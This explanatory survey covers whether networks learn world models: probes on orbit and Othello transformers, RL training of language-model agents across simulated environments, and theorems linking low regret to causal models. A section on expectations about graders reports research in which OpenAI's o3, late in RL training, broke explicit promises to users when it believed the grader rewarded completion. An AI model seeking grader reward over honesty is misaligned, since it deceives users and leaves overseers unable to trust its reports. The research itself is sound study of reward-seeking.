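### The inductive bias probe

A network might have learned most of Newtonian mechanics and have trouble only with forces, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It checks whether a network extrapolates from the true state, which is whatever determines what can happen next. The state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities for orbits, and the board for a board game.

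The researchers invent many small datasets in which the label of each input depends only on its state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset and have it label new inputs. They do not mark these labels right or wrong, because several ways of extrapolating may be consistent with the data. Instead, they calculate two scores:

respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

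For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line. Sequence A is "right", B is "right, stay" and C is "right, right". A and B both end at position 2, while C ends at position 3. Four datasets cover every way of labelling positions 2 and 3 with 0 or 1. The table shows the labels that four learners might give in the four datasets, in order.

| Learner | A | B | C | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
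|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the position | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the sequence's length | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses | random | random | random | 0 | 1 |

Even the first learner gives A and C the same label in two of the four datasets, because random labels for two positions match half the time. The table therefore uses rescaled scores, in which this learner gets 1 on both. The probe needs two scores because, as the last two rows show, a learner that always gives the same answer does perfectly on the first and one that guesses does perfectly on the second.

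Orbital states vary continuously, so the probe measures how close the network's outputs are to one another and compares this with the same measure for a predictor given the true state. Across 100 small datasets, the network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two games, the counter on a line (with up to five positions) and Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The networks saw only the sequence of moves. After training, their top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

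The table gives the probe's scores for five types of network. In each cell, the first number is for a network that had random weights before it trained on the small datasets, and the second is for one that had already trained on the game.

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
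| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, training on the game improved both scores for every network except the transformer, which got worse at distinguishing positions. In Othello, training made four of the five networks more consistent in treating equal boards alike, but all five got worse at distinguishing different boards. Some of the untrained networks' high scores for distinguishing boards probably reflect guesswork. The untrained simple recurrent network, for instance, scored 0.99 for distinguishing boards but only 0.23 for treating equal boards alike.

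The trained networks tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. On a line of five positions, a counter at position 2, 3 or 4 can go left, go right or stay, so a network can predict the legal moves there without knowing which of the three positions the counter is at. Many Othello boards also have the same legal moves as another board. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 when the legal moves differed. The other networks showed the same pattern in both games. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

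Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones a turn later, so distinguishing them can help a model predict later moves. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced how a transformer learns about squares that do not affect the next move. Predicting the next move provides no clear training signal about these squares, but later predictions that use the same information provide some. The network also uses the same weights at every turn, so what it learns about a square on turns when the square matters can carry over to turns when it doesn't. The network therefore learned these squares, though less reliably than the ones that affected the next move.

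### Does a failed probe show that the knowledge is missing?

Earlier work had found a representation of the board inside such networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random Othello games. They then trained a second, small network to predict the contents of each square from the transformer's internal activity. At best, the second network was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when given an untrained transformer's activity.

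*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an auxiliary network of this kind might itself work out the board from a record of the moves. The high error rate with the untrained transformer is some evidence against this, and an intervention gives stronger evidence. Li and colleagues altered the transformer's internal activity so that one square of the decoded board changed, then checked whether the predicted moves became legal for the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions wrongly included or omitted an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. The transformer was therefore using its internal board to predict moves.

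*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler form of this board. If each square is labeled "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty, its state corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Adding a vector along that direction is enough to change how the network represents the square.

These results are compatible with the low probe scores, because the two methods measure different things. Reading and editing the activity shows that the network has information about the board and uses it to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on the whole board when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

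The new task is also unusual because its labels are random, so two boards that differ by a single disc are as likely to have different labels as two boards with nothing in common. A network that represents every square perfectly might still extrapolate from one board to a similar one, which would be sensible in most tasks, and score lower for failing to distinguish them. This objection is weaker for the line, which has only a few positions to label.

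Results were more favourable on more natural tasks, such as judging whether the board had more black or white discs. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to make this judgement, prior training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. All five types of network benefited on all three such tasks, including the transformer, whose probe scores had not improved.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with better probe scores do better on new tasks, but their figures suggest the opposite. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between accuracy on the three tasks and a ratio that combines the two probe scores, without giving the sign. Recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but negative. This is largely because the untrained recurrent network had by far the highest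 ratio and very low accuracy. The probe may still reveal what a network relies on, but these data do not show that it predicts success on new tasks.

A small experiment shows that language models can have knowledge without applying it. Researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, 450 positions from a planet's orbit. They also gave the strength of the force at ten of these positions, without saying that it was a force. Most of the models' predictions of its strength at the other positions were poor. The models had read about Newton's law of gravity many times and could have stated it on request, but they failed to apply it.

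### Changing the design of the orbit network

The transformer trained only on orbits had no such text to draw on. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of its failure, starting with the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin as a list of 768 numbers, which are random at first. Neighbouring bins therefore start out no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

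The network had learned this only roughly. The best linear match Liu and colleagues found between these numbers and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86. On the resulting map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. A network with a poor map will get distances wrong, and therefore forces. The researchers acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a more complicated form.

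In smaller experiments with simple waves, the map improved with more data or fewer bins. Doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. But fewer bins make each position less precise, so the researchers tried giving coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers.

This created another problem, because the network predicts a long path from its own earlier predictions, and small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training trained the network to predict from imperfect inputs. With the best amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size. Without noise, bins could do better with plenty of data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

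The improved network fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues could read the dimensions and orientation of the orbit from the network's internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When they reduced its context, the number of past positions it received, from 100 to 2, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

They chose two positions because of the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δt,

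next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. Suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance causes an acceleration of 1, and Δt is 0.2. A straight line misses the planet's next position by about 0.04. Including the acceleration reduces the error to about 0.0001. A network that is given only two positions can therefore predict much more accurately if it computes the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

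The two networks would respond differently to an intervention, such as a collision that suddenly changed a planet's velocity. The force-based network would need only two new positions to continue correctly, while a network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions would at first mix the old orbit with the new one. On undisturbed orbits, however, longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, so a designer who compared the networks only by their accuracy on those orbits would choose the one that fits ellipses.

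The force-based network was also trained on simpler data than the original transformer. Liu and colleagues gave the sun the same mass in every simulation, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass by up to a factor of ten. The force-based network's two-position context is too short to infer the mass of an unfamiliar star, because measuring how sharply the path bends takes at least three positions. If the star in deployment were twice as heavy, the network would underestimate its pull at every step, however much of the orbit it had already processed. A network with a longer context, trained on many different stars, could learn to infer the mass. The short context is therefore a useful prior only if the star's mass is the same in deployment as in training.

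### General and specific assumptions

Other researchers had already recovered the law of gravity by building much more physics into a network. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) used 30 years of NASA data on the orbits of 31 bodies, including the sun, the planets and the larger moons. Its graph network had one node for each body and a link between every pair. The same small neural network calculated the force along each link from the distance and direction between the two bodies and a number attached to each body.

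The network's design imposed two of Newton's laws of motion. By the third law, two bodies pull on each other with equal and opposite forces, so the network calculated one force for each pair and reversed it to get the other. By the second law, acceleration is force divided by mass, so the network added up the forces on each body and divided the total by a trainable number assigned to that body. Training could therefore adjust these numbers until they worked as masses. The researchers also rotated the solar system at random during training, because the law of gravity is the same in every direction.

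Symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculated forces then found Newton's law of gravity. When the researchers replaced the neural network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others. A body's mass does not affect its own acceleration, so the masses of these bodies are almost impossible to determine from the orbits.

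| Study | Main assumptions in the design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | General-purpose transformer with coordinates in bins | Accurate orbits, no consistent law of force |
| Liu and colleagues, long context | Continuous coordinates, noisy history | Accurate orbits, internal activity encodes ellipses |
| Liu and colleagues, short context | The same, but only two past positions | Less accurate orbits, internal activity encodes forces |
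| Lemos and colleagues | Pairwise forces, Newton's second and third laws | Explicit law of gravity and most of the masses |

These studies used different data and tests, so the table does not isolate the effect of the assumptions. For example, Lemos and colleagues' symbolic regression could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while Vafa and colleagues' could also use sines, cosines and exponentials. Liu and colleagues read forces from the network's activity but did not obtain a formula.

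The published version of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that useful assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is convincing for continuous coordinates and noisy histories, which suit many physical systems. It is less convincing for the two-position context, which contains no information about gravity itself but was chosen because the researchers knew that Newton's laws have this form. Someone studying an unknown system could try several context lengths but would still need a way to identify the right one, and choosing by predictive accuracy would have led to the ellipses in this case.

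The more specific design of Lemos and colleagues achieved more, with real data and unknown masses, but it also depends more on its assumptions being right. This dependence is part of the general dispute over built-in structure. The design assumes that forces act between pairs of bodies, so no amount of data would make it fit a system in which three bodies interact in a way that pairwise forces cannot reproduce.

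Such choices are still necessary with larger networks trained on many kinds of physical system. According to *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), these networks generalise under some conditions and not others, depending heavily on their training data, size and architecture.

### Agents with inaccurate world models

An agent can also act successfully without accurate knowledge of how its environment works. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn an explicit world model, a network that predicts how the agent's internal representation of the environment will change after each action. The tasks were simple, such as swinging up a pole attached to a cart. The researchers compared the predicted representations with those the agents formed after seeing what actually happened.

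The agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards from camera images even though their predictions became inaccurate within a few steps, because the parts that estimated rewards and chose actions made up for the errors. When the researchers removed these parts from TD-MPC2 and planned with its world model alone, rewards fell sharply on two of the three tasks. The agent could still succeed on the third, which required planning only one step ahead.

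Reading an agent's internal activity would not necessarily reveal this fault. In an artificial example, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave an agent a perfect record of the current state and added errors only to its predictions of the next one. As the errors grew, the agent's rewards fell, but the researchers could still read the current state perfectly from its representation.

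## Language-model agents trained in built environments

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights, so their expectations about the world came almost entirely from their training environments. A language-model agent enters an environment with expectations it has already learned from predicting text, such as that fridges keep food cold. Training in a simulated household or shop then adds to these expectations or overrides them.

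### How the training works

ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text. The agent gets a task, such as putting a cooled apple on a table. It reads a description of its surroundings, writes some reasoning and a command, and receives a new description. It earns a reward if it completes the task. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated shop for a product that meets a customer's requirements. In a simulated office, an agent might look up orders and reply to customers. In a code repository, an agent edits files and runs tests, and its reward can depend on whether the final code passes tests.

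When the original system is unavailable, another language model can simulate it. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of past interactions and a memory of the current state, so that a file deleted early on would still be missing many steps later.

A common training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt the same task several times. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its score is

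Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards)

Training raises the probability of the text the agent wrote in attempts with positive scores and lowers the probability of the text from attempts with negative scores. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

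What a model has learned from text limits what it can learn from an environment. A model that succeeds in 4% of its attempts has a 28% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a chance of under 1%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* lists "rich-get-richer dynamics" among the ways a model's starting point affects later reinforcement learning.

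### Training in one environment and testing in others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how far such training carries over, using the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a text game about crafting items) and BabyAI (a grid world with coloured objects). They trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The table gives the 7B model's average scores out of 100.

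| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it had trained in but only 3.44 points in the others. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.32 points. Of the two models' 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 12 were lower than before training.

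Training carried over much better to new tasks in a familiar environment. After training only on the easier WebShop tasks, the 7B model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. The untrained model tended to type the customer's whole request into the search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA picked out the key details. It had carried over a search strategy, since facts from SearchQA would have been little help in finding products.

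The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where training in BabyAI lowered the 7B model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues believe that the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. The 3B model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.2 to 4.5. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which does little to help an agent correct wrong expectations about commands.

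Agents also tended to settle on an answer without checking it, like the language models that stopped testing blicket machines too soon. In every setting, GPT-5-mini classified more than 10% of errors as failures to check an answer.

The researchers then tested for forgetting by training the 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs of the five environments. Its score in the first environment fell by only two points on average. The largest drop, from 80.9 to 71.6, was in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. Training in all five environments, one after another or mixed together, also worked well.

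Gains in environments the model had never trained in were easier to lose. Training in TextCraft had raised its WebShop score to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. Training in ALFWorld and then WebShop reduced its BabyAI score to 49.7, well below the untrained model's 67.0. The paper's conclusion that the model forgot little therefore applies to skills it had trained on directly, not to those it had gained by transfer.

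These five environments differ in subject matter, commands and feedback, so the study's results don't show the separate effect of each. A comparison in *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating one difference, the format of a model's observations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played five episodes of the survival game Craftax in each of three formats. It earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when the map was a grid of text symbols, 3.7% when it was shown as images, and 0.3% when it was a list of coordinates and their contents. The rules were the same each time, although the formats left out slightly different details. An agent that has the relevant knowledge may therefore still fail in a new environment because it cannot use observations in the format it receives.

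The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, reached 51.4% in a single episode when given the symbol grid, extra guidance and a memory aid. Even current models are therefore some way from mastering this game, though one episode is limited evidence.

### A simulated office

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports broader transfer from a single realistic environment. The environment, Corecraft, simulates customer support at a fictional online seller of computer parts. The agent has 23 tools for looking up and changing more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, products and warranty policies.

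Working in such an environment depends partly on knowing how software behaves. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, using a tool that returned at most ten results. It received exactly ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. The tool's output didn't indicate that any orders were missing, but a person used to such systems would probably have suspected it.

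Experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each. In training, a language model judged the agent's final answer, and the reward was the share of criteria the answer met. In testing, the agent passed a task only if its answer met every criterion. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in one pass through 1,000 tasks, then tested it on 150 other Corecraft tasks and on outside benchmarks.

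| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Simple (single function calls) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (several calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in varied software) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most informative because the tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with computer parts. The share of tasks the model solved in all three test runs also rose, from 9.3% to 17.6%. The model averaged 33 steps per task, up from 28, which the researchers interpret as more thorough work.

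On three of the four outside benchmarks, the gain was larger than the average transfer that Xi and colleagues found. But GLM 4.6 has about 50 times as many parameters as the larger Qwen model. The outside benchmarks also all involve calling tools, as Corecraft does, so the interface probably changed less than it did from BabyAI to WebShop.

Mehta and colleagues credit the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of their environment, Corecraft. They did not train the same model on a simpler or less realistic version, so the experiment can't show which of these properties mattered, or whether any of them did. All six authors work at Surge AI, which makes Corecraft and other training environments, so the company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

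### Transfer from games

Some transfer is possible without realistic training environments. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 small text-based games, including puzzles, mazes and arcade games. They trained two other copies with similar settings, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 programming problems. All three models then attempted 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles in areas such as algebra, geometry and graphs.

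| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The model trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the model trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. This interval reflects the choice of test problems but not the variation between training runs, since there was only one run for each kind of training. Training on mathematics produced most of the same improvement, so little of it can be specific to games. With much tighter limits on the length of answers, the model trained on mathematics did best.

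Even in the main test, the model hit the length limit in 22.6% of its answers before training and 6.5% after training on games. Part of what carried over may have been a habit of reaching an answer sooner. The other two kinds of training also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this habit does not explain why games did better than programming.

The benefits of training on games did not extend to every kind of problem. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 78.6% before training and 78.4% afterwards. The success rate for repairs to real code repositories fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on the other, but neither change was statistically significant. The model improved on new versions of the 100 games, but the researchers did not test it on games with rules absent from training.

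### Learning what actions do

The training methods above reward an agent for its results and do not directly train it to predict what its actions will do. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, propose a method called PaW that does both. Ordinary training already produces a record of each step, consisting of the history so far, the agent's action and the next observation. PaW trains the same network to predict the observation from the history and the action:

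total loss = reward-based loss + λ × prediction loss

λ = 1 − (average reward / maximum reward)

The weight λ is calculated separately for each group of attempts at a task. It is about 0.25 if six of eight attempts succeed and 1 if all eight fail, so the agent gets more practice at prediction on tasks it fails more often. After training, the agent chooses actions as before, without having to predict anything first.

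Many observations contain unpredictable details, such as product codes. The usual prediction loss for a word is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave it. The gradient of this loss with respect to the word's logit has size 1 − p, so it is largest for the least predictable words. PaW instead uses the loss 1 − p, whose gradient has size p(1 − p). For a product code with a probability of 0.01, this reduces the gradient from 0.99 to about 0.01. PaW also ignores words that already have a probability above 0.2. These changes mattered, because agents trained with the usual loss did worse than agents with no prediction training.

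To check whether the agents were learning about consequences, the researchers also trained some on false ones, either shuffling the observations so that they no longer matched the actions or replacing them with random words. The table gives success rates on the standard tests for Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with GRPO for the reward-based part.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
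| With random observations | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With shuffled observations | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With true observations | 77.9% | 68.6% |

Most of the gain disappeared without the true observations, so it did not come just from having more to predict. The true records are also a sound basis for learning about causes. The agent's choice of action depends only on the history in its prompt and on chance, so once that history is known, no hidden variable can influence both the action and its result. The records can therefore be used to estimate P(next observation | history, do(action)), the effect of an intervention. Records of people's actions might not allow this, because people may respond to things the records leave out.

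The researchers then tested agents in ALFWorld environments that were not used in training. Success rose from 66.7% with GRPO alone to 76.3% with PaW, which suggests that knowing what actions do is useful in new households. But the paper reports results for the shuffled and random versions only on the standard tests, so this gain may have had another cause. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that training agents on observations changes how they explore during later reinforcement learning. Better exploration could help in a new household even if the agent did not understand the effects of its actions any better.

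Nothing in the paper suggests that actions had different effects in the new households. A stricter test of causal knowledge would change one effect, for instance by making the microwave cool food, and check whether the agent revised its expectation about the microwave while keeping its others. PaW also trains agents to predict only one step ahead. Such predictions can be accurate even if the agent hasn't learned the underlying rules, as with the networks that predicted orbits without learning the law of gravity.

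Lu and colleagues also report transfer from ALFWorld to WebShop. Agents trained only on ALFWorld's household tasks succeeded in 10.8% of WebShop's shopping tasks when trained with PaW, and 5.7% when trained with GRPO alone. But the same model without this training had succeeded in 11.3% when prompted to reason before each action. PaW may therefore have preserved an ability the model already had, rather than transferring knowledge from household tasks to shopping.

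The size of the benefit depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, PaW raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 77.6% to 80.6%, no more than the typical variation between training runs. For Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the success rate in WebShop from 4.0% to 62.2%. That model had succeeded too rarely for GRPO to work well alone, but it could learn to predict observations even from failed attempts. Once it began to succeed, it could learn from the rewards too.

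### Expectations about graders

Simulated shops, households and offices have little in common except that each has a grader (a program or model that scores the agent's work). An agent trained in many of them may learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. In training, this can look the same as doing what users and developers want, just as moving right looked the same as seeking the coin in CoinRun.

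Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

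A model that follows the grader's preference will break more promises in the first copy than in the second, while one that follows the leadership's preference will break more in the second. The comparison is a causal intervention because the researchers set the model's belief and left the task unchanged. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise this as a test.

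The models were two versions of OpenAI's o3, from earlier and later in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same pattern appeared in coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, though the trend varied in strength between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate experiment, an open model trained to cheat on tests became more than twice as sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences.

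Both sources of a language model's prior contributed to this behaviour. The model learned from text what the grader would reward, and it became more likely to act on that information during reinforcement learning.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels helped because the reward still depended on touching the coin. The same remedy may fail here because the reward comes from the grader. If the grader's judgement conflicts with the developers' intentions on a training task, the task rewards the agent that follows the grader. If they agree, an agent that follows the developers gets the same reward as one that follows the grader.

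More varied training might even strengthen the tendency to please the grader. Suppose training makes 10,000 updates, each environment has its own useful trick, and pleasing the grader works in all of them. Going from ten environments to 1,000 cuts the practice each trick gets from about 1,000 updates to about ten, while all 10,000 updates can still reinforce pleasing the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures in training that make some traits more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments like this one, which are mostly qualitative so far.

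A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports the idea that varied training encourages reward-seeking. In that model, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided training is varied enough. Variety should favour other general strategies for the same reason, including useful ones such as testing a guess before acting on it. Making training less varied to discourage reward-seeking might therefore also discourage some of these useful strategies.

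It is not yet clear how common the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model, or on how much and what kind of reinforcement learning it has had.

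## What has been proved about agents that cope with every change

An experiment can test an agent under only a few changes, and an agent that copes with those may fail under another. Since 2024, researchers have also assumed that an agent does well under every change in some large class, and derived what such an agent must know about its environment.

The best-known earlier result of this kind is the good regulator theorem of 1970. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a good controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets that description without modelling anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains that this result is much weaker than the claim people often cite the theorem for, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

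### Low regret under every local change

The theorems of Richens and Everitt concern an agent that makes a single decision. The environment is a causal model. The agent sees some of its variables, or none, and receives a payoff that depends on its decision and on the state of the environment. They make these assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any variable that influences the payoff. Labelling an image fits this description, but steering a car does not.
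- No single decision rule is best for every possible distribution of the variables. Otherwise, the agent could do well without knowing anything about its environment.
- The shifts are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as "set it to 0", "add 2" or "reverse it". A mixture chooses among several interventions with fixed probabilities.
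- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The agent's regret is at most δ under every one of these shifts, including shifts in variables that it cannot see.

If δ is zero, the agent's decisions under all these shifts determine both the arrows and the probabilities in the causal model of every variable that influences the payoff, directly or indirectly. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as one variable affecting how widely another varies but not its average, when only the average matters for the decision. If the probabilities in an environment come from any smooth distribution, such a coincidence has probability zero.

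Telling the agent what the shift is makes its task easier. Any knowledge this easier task requires is also required when the agent isn't told, because an agent that can cope without the information could also cope when given it, by ignoring it.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The treatment may cure some hidden diseases and may cause side effects. The doctor has to make good decisions without first trying things out on the new patients. To do this for every possible treatment, the doctor has to know how the diseases affect one another and cause symptoms.

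### How a change of mind reveals a probability

Suppose an agent must guess, without observing anything first, whether Y is 0 or 1, and earns one point for a correct guess. Y equals 1 with probability 0.7, so the best guess is 1.

Now suppose that someone will force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The agent knows q. The probability that Y equals 1 is then

P(Y=1) = 0.7 × (1 − q)

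The best guess changes from 1 to 0 when this probability falls below 0.5, which happens at q = 2/7. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 can ask the agent for its guess at many values of q and find where the guess changes. The observer can then calculate

P(Y=1) = 1 / (2 × (1 − 2/7)) = 0.7

The agent has never stated a probability, but its guesses have revealed one.

The observer can repeat this while setting another variable, X. In this example, X equals 1 a third of the time and raises the chance that Y equals 1.

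| Condition | Value of q at which the guess changes | Probability that Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X left alone | 2/7 | 0.7 |
| X set to 1 | 4/9 | 0.9 |
| X set to 0 | 1/6 | 0.6 |

The guess changes at one value of q when X is set to 1 and at another when X is set to 0, so X affects Y. If X and Y only shared a common cause, setting X would not affect Y, and the guess would change at q = 2/7 in both cases.

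The general proof works backwards from the payoff, starting with the variables that affect it directly, then finding their causes, then the causes of those causes. To test whether one variable is a direct cause of another, the observer sets all the possible causes to fixed values, then changes only the variable being tested. Richens and Everitt find it surprising that this works, because the observer records only the agent's decision. That decision is enough to recover relations between variables that neither the observer nor the agent can see.

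A small regret makes the observer's estimate less precise. If the agent may lose up to 0.05 points per guess, its guess could change anywhere between q = 0.25 and q = 0.32, so the observer's estimate of the 0.7 could be anything from 0.67 to 0.74. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the range, to between 0.64 and 0.78. Richens and Everitt prove that whenever the regret is small, the worst-case error grows in proportion to it. The observer may therefore miss weak causes. In this example, the observer could not detect an X that moved the probability of Y only from 0.70 to 0.72.

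The researchers tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which affected the other. The regret limit was a proportion of the difference between the expected payoffs of the two possible decisions before any shift. With a limit of 30%, the method still found the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers did not train agents for this test. They calculated the best decision in each case, and chose at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the limit. The test shows that the method tolerates errors of this kind, but a trained network's errors may be less random.

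### From a causal model to good decisions

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can calculate the best decision under any of these shifts, and many others, for any payoff that depends on the decision and the modelled variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error.

In the example above, suppose someone sets X to 0 and a correct guess of 0 now earns three points instead of one. Y then equals 1 with probability 0.6, so guessing 1 earns 0.6 points on average and guessing 0 earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The best guess is now 0. This answer follows from the model without any new data, even though both the conditions and the payoff have changed.

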